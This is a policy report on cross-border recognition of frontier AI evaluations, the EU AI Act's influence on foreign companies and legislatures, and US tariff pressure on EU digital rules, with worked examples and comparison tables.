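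Their international network has since worked on common methods. It completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and South Korea take part, so officials from most of the markets where the Canadian developer sells its model can compare methods directly.

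Some pairs of countries are going further. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). This resembles the early stage of the medicine agreement, although the wording is cautious and neither country promised to act on the other's results.

Joint testing also depends on access to the models, which a developer's home government can restrict. The Trump administration had asked American companies not to give Britain's institute new models before release. It has now reversed that decision, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A country that had closed its own testing programme to rely on Britain's would have lost its pre-release information on those models while the request stood. The Swiss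 device makers had a similar experience.

Governments seem more interested in common testing than they were a year ago. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from November, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. If more countries made testing compulsory, developers would have a much stronger reason to ask for recognition, because voluntary testing leaves little for another country's test to replace.

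A **mapping** is a more modest tool, a table that shows which parts of one framework correspond to parts of another. In 2023 NIST and Singapore's government published a mapping between NIST's risk framework and AI Verify, Singapore's set of tests. A company that has documented its work under one framework can see what it still has to do under the other. The mapping does not oblige a regulator to accept anything, and two frameworks can both cover "robustness" but require very different tests.

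Wasi and colleagues want to automate such comparisons. They propose that each AI system come with a file in a standard format listing its results on common measures, so that a regulator's software could check them against local law. They compare the file to the lists of components that now come with much software. Those lists spread without a treaty because the US government required them from its suppliers. The idea could work for AI too, but the measures they start with are bias, energy use and the origin of training data. A frontier regulator would also need an entry for dangerous capabilities, the one on which experts agree least.

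Finally, **a law can accept compliance with another regime**. California and New York allow this for federal rules on incident reporting. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, went further and let companies reuse an impact assessment prepared for another law if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect to the one Colorado required. A frontier AI law could do the same for evaluations by listing the foreign institutes whose results count. A country could write such a clause without waiting for its trading partners, and could remove an institute that did poor work. Developers would have less certainty than under a treaty.

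### One evaluation offered to three regulators

In the earlier example, a Canadian developer releases a model in March 2027. A laboratory in Toronto recruits 200 people with no training in biology. Half use the model and half use only a search engine. They all attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need some of the same skills as growing a virus. The people who mark the results don't know who was in which group. Of the 100 people in each group, 14 succeed with the model and 11 succeed without it.

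The developer's safety framework sets the maximum acceptable increase at 10 percentage points. The developer offers the trial to the AI Office, South Korea's science ministry and California, where the attorney general enforces the law. The table lists what each would have to trust. The entries are judgements, because none of the three has published rules for accepting a foreign trial of this kind.

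| What must be true | AI Office | South Korea's science ministry | California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory was competent and independent | Must be convinced | Must be convinced, if it relies on the trial | Needs a truthful account of how far outsiders were involved |
| People used the version of the model that will go on sale | Must be convinced | Must be convinced | Needs the published report to describe the right model |
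| The tasks are a fair guide to the real danger | Must be convinced | Must be convinced, including for users writing in Korean | Need not decide, unless the developer's account is misleading |
| An increase of 10 points is an acceptable limit | Can challenge the developer's choice | Would judge the risk under Korean law | Leaves the choice to the developer |
| Details left out for security would not change the answer | May ask to see them | May ask to see them | Allows some redactions |

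California has the least to recognise because it does not license models. Its officials mainly have to trust that the developer has described the trial honestly and followed its own framework.

The AI Office could trust the laboratory completely and still reject the developer's conclusion. The measured increase is 3 points, but with groups this small, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 12. The trial therefore can't rule out an increase above the developer's limit. With about 175 people in each group and the same success rates, the top of the interval would have been just under 10 points. A regulator that accepts a foreign test accepts its measurements, but it would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

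South Korea's ministry might instead worry about language, because a trial in which everyone wrote in English would provide little evidence of whether the model's safeguards work equally well in Korean. The ministry could accept the Toronto results and ask for a short additional test in Korean, which would be cheaper than repeating the whole trial.

All three would also need to know when the evidence expires, because developers update their models, and better tools built around a model can make it more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change. A recognition agreement would have to specify which changes require a new test. Otherwise, one country would rely on results that the other already considered out of date.

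### Choosing the friendliest tester

If three markets accept results from any recognised laboratory, a developer has a reason to look for the most lenient laboratory. Laboratories also have a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may lose customers. Faveri and colleagues describe a similar danger, that companies operating across borders may shop for the easiest regulator, and want more consistent rules partly to prevent it.

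Common rules were not enough for medical devices in the EU, because the quality of assessors varied. A certificate from one assessor, called a notified body, allows a device to be sold across the bloc. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a badly designed hip implant and found assessors willing to help it towards approval. The EU later tightened its supervision of notified bodies.

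Relying on one tester also makes it more likely that dangers will be missed, even if that tester is honest. Suppose laboratories in three countries each have a 70 per cent chance of noticing a dangerous capability, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would catch it about 97 per cent of the time. If two of the countries stopped testing and relied on the third, the figure would fall to 70 per cent. Real laboratories share methods and would often miss the same things, so the loss would be smaller, though not zero. However, giving fewer testers deep access to a model would also reduce the chances for someone to leak or steal it.

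Governments can reduce the problem by taking the choice of tester away from the developer. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. An experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, published in 2013, assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution. The incentives in frontier AI testing are much the same, although there are fewer qualified testers and the developers are far more secretive than the factories were.

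An agreement on frontier testing could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a common fund and the regulators would assign the laboratory. The developer would have to disclose every dangerous-capability test it had commissioned, so that it could not hire several laboratories and submit only the most favourable report. Each country would keep the right to retest a model itself and to stop accepting results from a laboratory that had missed something serious. The EU and the United States kept a similar safeguard for medicines, and either can still send its own inspectors to a factory the other has approved.

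## Are companies and legislatures outside Europe adopting the EU's AI rules?

Most leading Western AI developers have agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice, but few legislatures outside Europe have copied the AI Act. Several have borrowed its method of sorting AI uses by risk, and South Korea has enacted frontier-model duties similar to the EU's. So far, the AI Act has had much less influence abroad than the EU's data protection law.

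In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of European rules the Brussels effect. In a de facto Brussels effect, companies apply EU requirements outside the EU where no law requires it. In a de jure Brussels effect, other jurisdictions write EU-style requirements into their own law. The scholar Graham Greenleaf points out in *EU AI Act* that people often use the phrase loosely, and he treats a law's direct reach over foreign companies as a separate matter. A Canadian developer that tests a model because it sells that model in Paris is obeying a law that binds it. A de facto effect begins when the developer gives its customers in Toronto the same protection.

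### Bradford's five conditions

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* (Almada, 2025) lists the five conditions under which Bradford expects companies to apply EU rules everywhere. Frontier models meet some of these conditions better than others.

For the EU's AI rules to spread, its market must be big enough that companies want to stay in it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) estimated in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the EU makes up at least 15 per cent of the world's AI market, so a developer would lose a lot by leaving. A developer short of chips might lose less, because it could sell the same computing capacity elsewhere.

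The EU needs regulatory capacity, meaning the ability to write workable rules and enforce them. The AI Office has hired technical and legal experts, but the Commission has only been able to fine frontier developers since August 2026, so nobody yet knows how strict it will be.

The EU's rules can change what companies do abroad only where they are stricter than local rules. Its rules for frontier AI are stricter in most ways than those of California and New York, since neither state requires outside evaluation or can stop a release. But New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than some of the EU's, so a developer that complies with the EU's rules does not automatically comply with New York's.

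Bradford argues that a rule works best if it applies to inelastic targets, which can't easily move away, such as consumers. The AI Act applies to models on the European market, so a developer can't escape it by moving its laboratory from Paris to Toronto. Siegmann and Anderljung add the condition that demand doesn't fall much when a rule makes the product more expensive or worse. Every seller in the EU faces the same rule, but a developer that kept the European restrictions elsewhere could lose customers to a rival that didn't.

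**Non-divisibility.** It must be difficult or expensive to make a separate version for Europe. For frontier models, this depends on the duty.

### One training run, several versions

Siegmann and Anderljung describe the company's choice as a comparison of profits. Once it has decided to stay in Europe, it will also sell the European version elsewhere if:

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue from selling the European version outside the EU, and V₁ is the running cost of complying with EU rules there. R₂ and V₂ are the revenue and running compliance costs of a separate non-European version. F is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of maintaining two products instead of one.

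Suppose the EU orders developers to leave detailed virology papers out of their training data. A Canadian developer expects to lose $40 million in sales outside Europe if it sells the restricted model there, but training a second model would cost $300 million. If the other costs are negligible, it will sell the European model everywhere. Now suppose the EU only requires a filter that blocks certain answers. Using the filter everywhere would cost the developer $10 million in lost sales, while switching it off for customers outside Europe would cost $1 million, so it would make two versions.

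Siegmann and Anderljung call the expensive kind of separation "early forking", because the company must make a fundamental change early in development. The table applies this idea to the EU's main duties for frontier models and some simpler duties that apply when people use a model.

| Duty | What the developer has to change | Can it confine the change to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Respect EU copyright rules when collecting training data | The training data | Hardly, unless it trains a second model |
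| Reduce dangerous capabilities | Training, or filters around the model | Depends on the method |
| Evaluate the model before release | Its testing programme | Yes, by releasing the model elsewhere first, but the results concern the same model |
| Protect the weights from theft | Security wherever it keeps a copy | No, because a thief could take any copy |
| Publish a summary of the training data | A public document | No, because anyone can read it |
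| Send a safety report to the AI Office | A confidential document | Yes |
| Label or filter output | Software around the model | Yes |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | The release date | Yes |

The AI Act has few rules that directly govern how developers train models. Developers can often reduce systemic risks with filters or account checks instead. Copyright is the clearest exception. According to the Act's preamble, a developer that sells in Europe should respect EU copyright law wherever it trains the model. The EU rule most likely to change models worldwide may therefore be the requirement to respect authors' wishes, rather than any rule meant to prevent catastrophes.

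### Which companies cite the AI Act

Very few companies cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures, but 47 per cent of those that do have their headquarters outside the EU. Hajdari reports this figure in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, citing a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. The foundation treats it as evidence of a Brussels effect. The company counts in the table are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

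| Group | Share of all companies | Number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the analysis | 100% | 2,973 |
| Claim to follow any AI governance framework | 13% | 390 |
| Cite the AI Act | 7% | 205 |
| Cite the AI Act from outside the EU | 3% | 95 |

About 33 companies in the last group, or 35 per cent, are American. Most of the rest are in Asia or in European countries outside the EU, such as Britain and Switzerland. Technology companies are the most interested, and one in five American IT firms in the data cites the Act. The Foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

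The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, found that 53 per cent of the companies that follow a framework cite the AI Act, compared with 12 per cent for NIST's risk framework and 10 per cent for ISO/IEC standards. The comparison is a little unfair because the Act is a law and the other two are voluntary.

Citing the Act doesn't show that a company complies with it, let alone outside Europe. The Initiative used a language model to read companies' public documents and record what they explicitly claimed, and its staff checked at least a tenth of the results. Companies could also correct or add to their entries. This is a reasonable way to measure what companies disclose, but a company may mention the Act to reassure investors or because its lawyers consider it a risk. It could also follow the Act without mentioning it.

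Many of the foreign companies may be subject to the Act. Hajdari's article first describes them as having no legal obligation to follow it, but later explains that the Act covers foreign firms whose systems people use in the EU. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* (2026) says the Act can apply to a foreign provider just because someone uses its system's output in the EU, and calls this part of the law difficult.

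The companies' disclosures also suggest that practice lags behind policy. Only 12.4 per cent of the companies in the Initiative's report disclose a policy requiring human oversight of AI systems. Among the 836 that report some kind of impact assessment, fewer than three in ten disclose such a policy. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so a company that cites them now may be describing plans rather than current practice.

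A better test would compare what companies do inside and outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung cite such a study of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In 2019, Jeremy Colvin, a Princeton student, found that 58 per cent of popular websites offered American users both the right to have their data deleted and the right to take it elsewhere. For the AI Act, a researcher could check whether a hiring tool keeps the same records in Ohio as in Milan. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

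### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Thomson Reuters data mostly concern companies that use AI, so the Code's signatories are better evidence about frontier developers. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

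Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta must still comply with the Act, as Euronews (2025) noted two weeks later. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories.

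These choices fit the theory quite well. *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), from the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, predicted that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even at home. Most stayed and signed. xAI accepted the safety chapter but publicly objected to the copyright rules, which are the hardest to confine to Europe. But one company's objection is weak evidence, and xAI may have had other reasons.

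A developer that signs the Code commits to certain conduct towards European regulators but promises nothing to customers in Canada. Those customers may benefit anyway, because the developer is evaluating the same model it sells to them, and better security protects the model's weights from thieves everywhere. If the tests lead the developer to retrain the model, Canadians will probably get the safer version too, but they may not get a filter added for the European service.

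Developers don't always do what the Act requires, even in Europe. The duty to publish a summary of training data began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines. During that year, some companies published only a paragraph or two about their data, according to Tech Policy Press' *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency*. Once fines became possible, AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries, many of them new, and thought another 20 models should have had one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The improvement suggests that enforcement affects developers' compliance more than a signature does.

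### Did the Code change companies' safety frameworks?

Clear examples of the Code changing the safety frameworks that developers apply worldwide are hard to find. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks in 2023 or 2024, before the Code existed. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such frameworks. The Code later required something very similar, so the EU seems to have taken the idea from the companies. Meta also published a framework in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code.

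Harmful manipulation is the most plausible example of European influence. OpenAI removed persuasion from the main risks in its framework in April 2025. The Code, published that July, made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. In September, Google DeepMind added a danger level for harmful manipulation to its own framework, which isn't limited to Europe. The timing suggests that the Code influenced this decision, but the company had been studying manipulation for some time and might have added the level anyway.

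Later changes are even harder to attribute to the EU. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A company that improves its framework now may be responding to California's law, the EU's rules or its own test results.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have often responded to EU law by keeping a product out of Europe for a while. The best-known cases concern privacy and competition law:

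- **Google** opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU, where the Irish privacy regulator wanted more information. Bard arrived there in July.
- **Meta** announced in July 2024 that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 then denied people and companies in the EU the right to use the multimodal versions directly.
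- **Apple** held back its Apple Intelligence features in 2024 because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025.
- **OpenAI** launched its video generator Sora in the United States and many other countries in December 2024, but not in the EU until the following February.

These delays show that a developer can release a model later in Europe even if it can't afford to build a separate European version. Customers elsewhere get the model straight away, without any changes that European regulators might want. The delays don't show how companies respond to the AI Act's duties for frontier models, because those duties only began in August 2025.

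Most of the delays lasted months, which suggests that companies still considered the European market worthwhile. But *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect*, a Brussels Times opinion article fairly hopeful about the Act's influence, acknowledges that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

### What other legislatures copied

The AI Act has inspired few other governments, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a Washington think tank. Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks and that Peru had already passed laws that echo the EU's. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland had chosen lighter approaches. Norway is incorporating the Act, but more from treaty duty than imitation, because it belongs to the European Economic Area, which requires it to adopt much of the EU's market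 law.

The table brings the picture up to December 2026. Its last column is a judgement, because legislators rarely explain where each clause came from.

| Place | What resembles the AI Act | What differs | Did the EU cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Risk categories; safety duties above a compute threshold | No bans; small fines; a higher threshold | Partly |
| Brazil (bill) | Risk categories; bans; duties for general-purpose models | Payment for copyrighted training data | Largely |
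| Canada (failed bill) | Duties for "high-impact" systems | Left most details to later regulations | Partly |
| Peru | Lists of prohibited and high-risk uses | Weak oversight | Probably |
| Vietnam | Risk categories; conformity assessment | Three levels of risk, with banned acts listed separately | Probably |
| Japan | Very little | No fines; mainly promotes AI | No |
| Colorado | Duties for developers and users of high-risk systems | Concentrates on discrimination | Partly |
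| California and New York | Duties for frontier developers | Developers set their own limits | Little sign of it |

**Brazil** is the strongest case of deliberate borrowing. The OECD's database of AI policies records that the country's AI bill, introduced in May 2023, draws inspiration from the EU's AI Act, among other models. *Brazil's AI Act*, a comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, finds that both rest on the premise that riskier systems should face stricter duties. The version the Senate passed in December 2024 also uses the EU's concept of systemic risk for general-purpose models.

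Brazilian politics changed the bill considerably. Shortly before the Senate vote, the senator responsible for revising the text removed worker protections at the request of the national industry confederation, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*. But the bill goes further than the EU in one area, because it would make developers pay for copyrighted works they use to train commercial systems, The Rio Times reports.

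The bill has since stalled. The lower house missed its planned May 2026 vote and had set no new date by August, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). In October the bill was still in the lower house, now with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026)).

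**South Korea** adopted the EU's language of risk and transparency but left out its heavy checks before a product goes on sale. Bologa notes that developers of "high-impact" systems don't need an outside audit, and that the law comes with tax breaks and research money for South Korean AI companies. The safety duties for the most capable models are closer to the EU's, but the compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, before the EU had settled on 10²⁵. South Korea seems to have combined ideas from the EU and the US.

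**Canada** introduced its AI bill in June 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The government later suggested amendments on general-purpose systems, partly to bring the bill closer to European law. The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament's session ended early, although Bologa described it as uncertain. No replacement appears to have become law. The failure had a lot to do with Canadian politics, so it isn't strong evidence that Canada rejected the European model.

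Peru and Vietnam have gone further. Peru passed a short framework law in July 2023, almost a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, and a government decree added lists of prohibited and high-risk uses in September 2025. Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, sorts systems into high, medium and low risk and requires conformity assessment for high-risk ones. The structure looks European, but both countries will have to find inspectors who can judge whether a system complies. Almada expects a shortage of technical and legal expertise to stop many countries from copying the Act's harder parts.

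Japan had the expertise to copy the EU's AI Act but chose not to. The AI law it passed in May 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy but doesn't fine them if they refuse.

American states have borrowed more from the EU's rules on high-risk uses than from its frontier rules. Almada reports that American lawyers describe Colorado's 2024 law as influenced by the EU. Like the AI Act, the law sets separate duties for companies that develop high-risk systems and companies that use them. But Colorado postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025, and Texas removed most of the comparable duties from its bill before passing it that June. Each state's technology industry had a chance to object, and the EU had nothing to offer the states in return for adopting its rules.

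### How the 2022 predictions turned out

Siegmann and Anderljung published their predictions three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but they noted that legislators might add one.

| Prediction in 2022 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will apply the EU's rules for medical devices, and perhaps hiring tools, outside Europe | Too early to tell, because the duties haven't begun |
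| Some developers of general-purpose models will do the same, especially if complying affects early training | Partly right: most big Western developers signed the Code, but there is little evidence of changes to training |
| Some companies will label AI content worldwide | Unclear, because China and South Korea have labelling rules of their own |
| Other countries will copy some requirements for high-risk systems | Right for a few countries |
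| The US federal government is unlikely to copy the Act, but some states may | Right |
| China is more likely than the United States to copy parts of the Act | Little sign of it |
| The EU will influence AI rules more than the United States or China does | Partly right, but less so for frontier models |

Siegmann and Anderljung hedged their predictions, which makes them hard to prove wrong. They did well on the United States and on which duties would be expensive to confine to Europe, but they were probably too optimistic about other legislatures adopting the EU's rules. They considered China a plausible imitator because it had modeled laws on the EU's rules for chemicals, hazardous substances and privacy, but they also noted that it had begun to regulate algorithms before the EU. Almada finds that China has since largely followed its own path.

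### Why data protection law spread further

Countries have less to gain from copying the AI Act than they had from copying the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the European Commission can decide that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, and companies may then send data there from the EU without extra safeguards. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, notes that this made other countries keen to meet the GDPR's standards. The AI Act offers no similar reward. Developers in a country that copies it still have to comply with the EU's own version, and, as with the Canadian testing laboratories, the EU doesn't have to accept certificates issued under the foreign law.

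The GDPR also followed decades of similar laws. The EU had passed its first data protection directive in 1995, and some scholars credit part of the spread of these rules to an older treaty of the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation. By the time the EU adopted the GDPR, many countries already had a privacy regulator and understood the basic ideas. No country had comparable experience testing frontier models when the EU adopted the AI Act.

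In 2018, a little over two years after the EU adopted the GDPR, California and Brazil both passed privacy laws that were partly influenced by it. Slightly more time has now passed since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but Brazil hasn't passed its AI bill, and California's frontier AI law follows a different model.

Bologa observes that almost all governments agree on the need to protect privacy, while many expect AI to bring more benefits than risks. A government that hopes to build its own AI industry may not want rules that require expensive assessments before a start-up can sell anything.

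### Should anyone want the Act to spread?

The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that a successful Brussels effect could do harm. In Crum's summary of their argument, the AI Act is meant to protect fundamental rights but relies on the methods of product safety law, which are poorly suited to the job. It is much harder to measure whether a surveillance system makes people afraid to attend a protest than to measure how often a toaster catches fire. The EU wrote the Act this way partly because it has limited power to legislate on rights. A country without that limit could write stronger protections than it would get by copying the Act.

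This argument is good for hiring tools and surveillance but weaker for frontier models. A model that could help someone make a pathogen is a safety risk, and testing before release is a sensible response. Countries can also copy the EU's rules without copying the flaw. Almada notes that Brazil's bill tries to strengthen the protection of fundamental rights.

Crum questions whether the EU is setting a standard for others. Because nobody knows which rules work best, Crum expects governments to try different ones, watch each other's results and copy selectively. Political scientists call this experimentalist governance. The EU would learn from others as well as teach them, and the rules might converge over time without any one government leading.

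The origins of the frontier rules fit this account better than a one-way Brussels effect. The EU took its definition of AI largely from the OECD, and its Code requires frameworks like those developers had already written. It also adopted a compute threshold soon after the United States did. But so far governments have mostly borrowed each other's ideas before anyone knew whether they worked. To learn in Crum's sense, they would have to compare results, for example by checking whether outside evaluators in Europe find dangers that Californian developers miss.

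Others think the EU has damaged its influence by retreating. *Risk without borders*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, warned that the Digital Omnibus would narrow the AI Act and hurt the EU's reputation. It also found that the Act covers malicious uses of AI unevenly and doesn't directly cover biological weapons. Other EU laws fill some of the gaps, but a country that copied only the AI Act wouldn't get those laws.

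Part of this criticism is out of date. The final Omnibus's ban on tools for making abusive sexual images fills a gap Elcano had listed, and the Code covers biological weapons. The delays in the Omnibus apply to high-risk uses, so they could discourage countries such as Brazil from adopting that part of the Act but have little effect on the example the EU sets on frontier models.

Mok (2025), in *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, concludes more generally that Europe has to move from exporting regulation to exercising genuine governance. For frontier models, that would mean showing other governments that the AI Office can find a dangerous model and get its developer to fix it. A few successful cases would probably persuade more legislators than the text of the Act has.

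### Is California or China exporting rules instead?

California has one advantage over Brussels because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there. The internal-use summaries that California's law requires can cover a model before customers in any country have access to it, and regulators and researchers everywhere can read the published frameworks. But developers set their own limits, so the law does more to spread transparency to other countries than to spread safety.

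The clearest case of one legislature copying another's frontier AI rules also involves California. New York rewrote its own law to match California's, often word for word. Siegmann and Anderljung had anticipated something similar, suggesting that California's AI rules might influence federal law as its environmental rules had.

California, New York and South Korea now use the same numerical threshold as the Biden administration's order, which is no longer in force. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to export AI rules because its own would be weaker than the EU's, but they didn't consider that other legislators might copy a number from a defunct rule.

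China has less influence through companies' voluntary compliance. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that foreign companies often make separate products for the Chinese market, so Chinese rules don't affect what they sell elsewhere. But Chinese models can carry Chinese rules abroad. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download from January 2025, avoided questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre or gave the Chinese government's official answers. The restrictions were partly in the weights, so some remained when people ran the model in countries without such rules.

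In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer those questions and released its own version. Anyone with the weights and enough skill could likewise remove a safeguard that the EU had required, such as training a model to refuse requests about biological weapons. A rule can therefore affect how a downloadable model is first trained without controlling the versions that people use.

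## Can tariff threats weaken another country's AI rules?

Tariff threats can change another country's digital policy. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. But the United States has mostly used such threats against taxes, competition law and platform rules, and there is little evidence so far that they have weakened a law on frontier AI.

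### How Section 301 works

The main legal tool is Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974. It allows tariffs against foreign practices that the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden its commerce. A case usually goes through four steps:

1. USTR opens an investigation, on its own initiative or after a petition, and asks the foreign government for consultations.
2. Companies and other interested parties send comments, and USTR usually holds a hearing.
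3. USTR decides whether the practice meets the legal test, normally within a year.
4. If it does, USTR proposes a response and takes more comments. It can then impose tariffs, restrict foreign services or charge fees on them, or settle with the other government.

USTR (2025) opened its case against Brazil on 15 July 2025. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said it concerned "attacks on American social media companies" among other things. USTR ruled against Brazil on 1 June 2026 and announced its response on 15 July 2026. The case also covered electronic payments, ethanol, corruption and deforestation, so it is unclear how much of the response was about digital rules.

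In a WTO case, a panel of outsiders decides whether a government has broken a treaty. Under Section 301, USTR judges its own complaint, and the foreign practice need not break any treaty. A government that wins at the WTO needs permission to retaliate, can't retaliate by more than the harm it suffered, and should normally start with the sector in dispute. USTR can put tariffs on goods unrelated to its complaint. If it put a tariff on European cars in a dispute about online platforms, carmakers would have a reason to lobby against a law that doesn't apply to them.

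The EU challenged the statute itself in *US–Section 301 Trade Act* (2000), because WTO members may not decide for themselves that another member has broken WTO rules. The panel found that the statute's wording risked allowing this, but ruled for the United States because it had promised not to make such a finding before the WTO had ruled. But in 2020 another panel found that American tariffs on China under Section 301 broke GATT, partly because they applied only to Chinese goods. The United States appealed to the empty Appellate Body, so the ruling had no effect. The EU could expect much the same if it won a case.

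A sound safety rule could therefore survive a WTO complaint and still lead to a US tariff. In the earlier example, the EU requires an outside test for every model above a compute threshold. It could tell a WTO panel that computing power is a fair guide to danger. Under Section 301, it would have to persuade USTR, which might care more that the rule burdened seven of eight American models and only one of six European ones.

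### From the Turnberry deal to the Google fine

In July 2025 President Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, struck a trade deal at Turnberry in Scotland. The two sides published the details in a joint statement on 21 August. *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* (Bermingham, 2025) reports that the EU accepted tariffs of 15 per cent on most of its exports. The EU also said it would buy $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt US security standards to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern", a phrase that usually means China. The chip terms concern who gets the hardware and don't affect what developers must test.

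The digital terms were vaguer. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", as quoted in *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026). The EU also ruled out charging online companies fees for using telecoms networks. But the statement didn't specify which barriers were unjustified, and the Commission considers its digital laws justified. Within days, Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes and regulations.

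By December the United States was refusing to lower its steel and aluminium tariffs unless the EU eased some of its digital rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied, "We are going to protect our tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules*, 2025). Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that USTR then threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the software firm SAP and Mistral, Europe's best-known frontier AI developer. The United States could therefore penalise Mistral because of how the EU treats Google.

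The EU took almost a year to approve its side of the deal. Trump had threatened to take Greenland, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down his largest tariffs. The European Parliament approved the deal in June by 440 votes to 151, but this left the future of the platform laws unresolved (Stan (2026), *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*). Member states gave final approval on 25 June, shortly before Trump's 4 July deadline (The Straits Times' *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (2026)). The EU's concessions expire in December 2029, and it can suspend them if the United States hasn't kept its side by the end of 2026 (Steptoe's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*).

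On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and stopped app developers from telling users about cheaper offers elsewhere. The next day Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation, promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

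USTR doesn't appear to have formally opened that investigation by early December, but it has pressed the EU on other laws. In August the United States complained about European rules on supply chains, and USTR has since been examining the EU's carbon charge on imports, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. Announcing an investigation may be more useful to the United States than opening one, because it worries the other side without requiring USTR to write down its evidence or abandon the Turnberry deal.

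The EU does face new tariffs, but for a different reason. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reports that in November 2026 USTR found that 14 economies, including the EU, had practices that led to too much industrial capacity. USTR proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027. The investigation concerns manufacturing and began in March, four months before the Google fine, so it is not evidence of retaliation against digital rules. The EU could still try to negotiate over the tariff and its digital rules together.

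### Has the AI Act been a formal target?

USTR does not appear to have opened a Section 301 case against the AI Act. Its list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, includes digital taxes and Brazil's digital trade rules but no AI safety law. The table adds the main cases from later in 2026.

| Section 301 action | Subject | AI safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 jurisdictions, 2019–20 | Taxes on digital services | No |
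| Brazil, 2025 | Digital trade, payments and several other subjects | USTR's announcement didn't name Brazil's AI bill |
| 60 economies, March 2026 | Imports made with forced labour | No |
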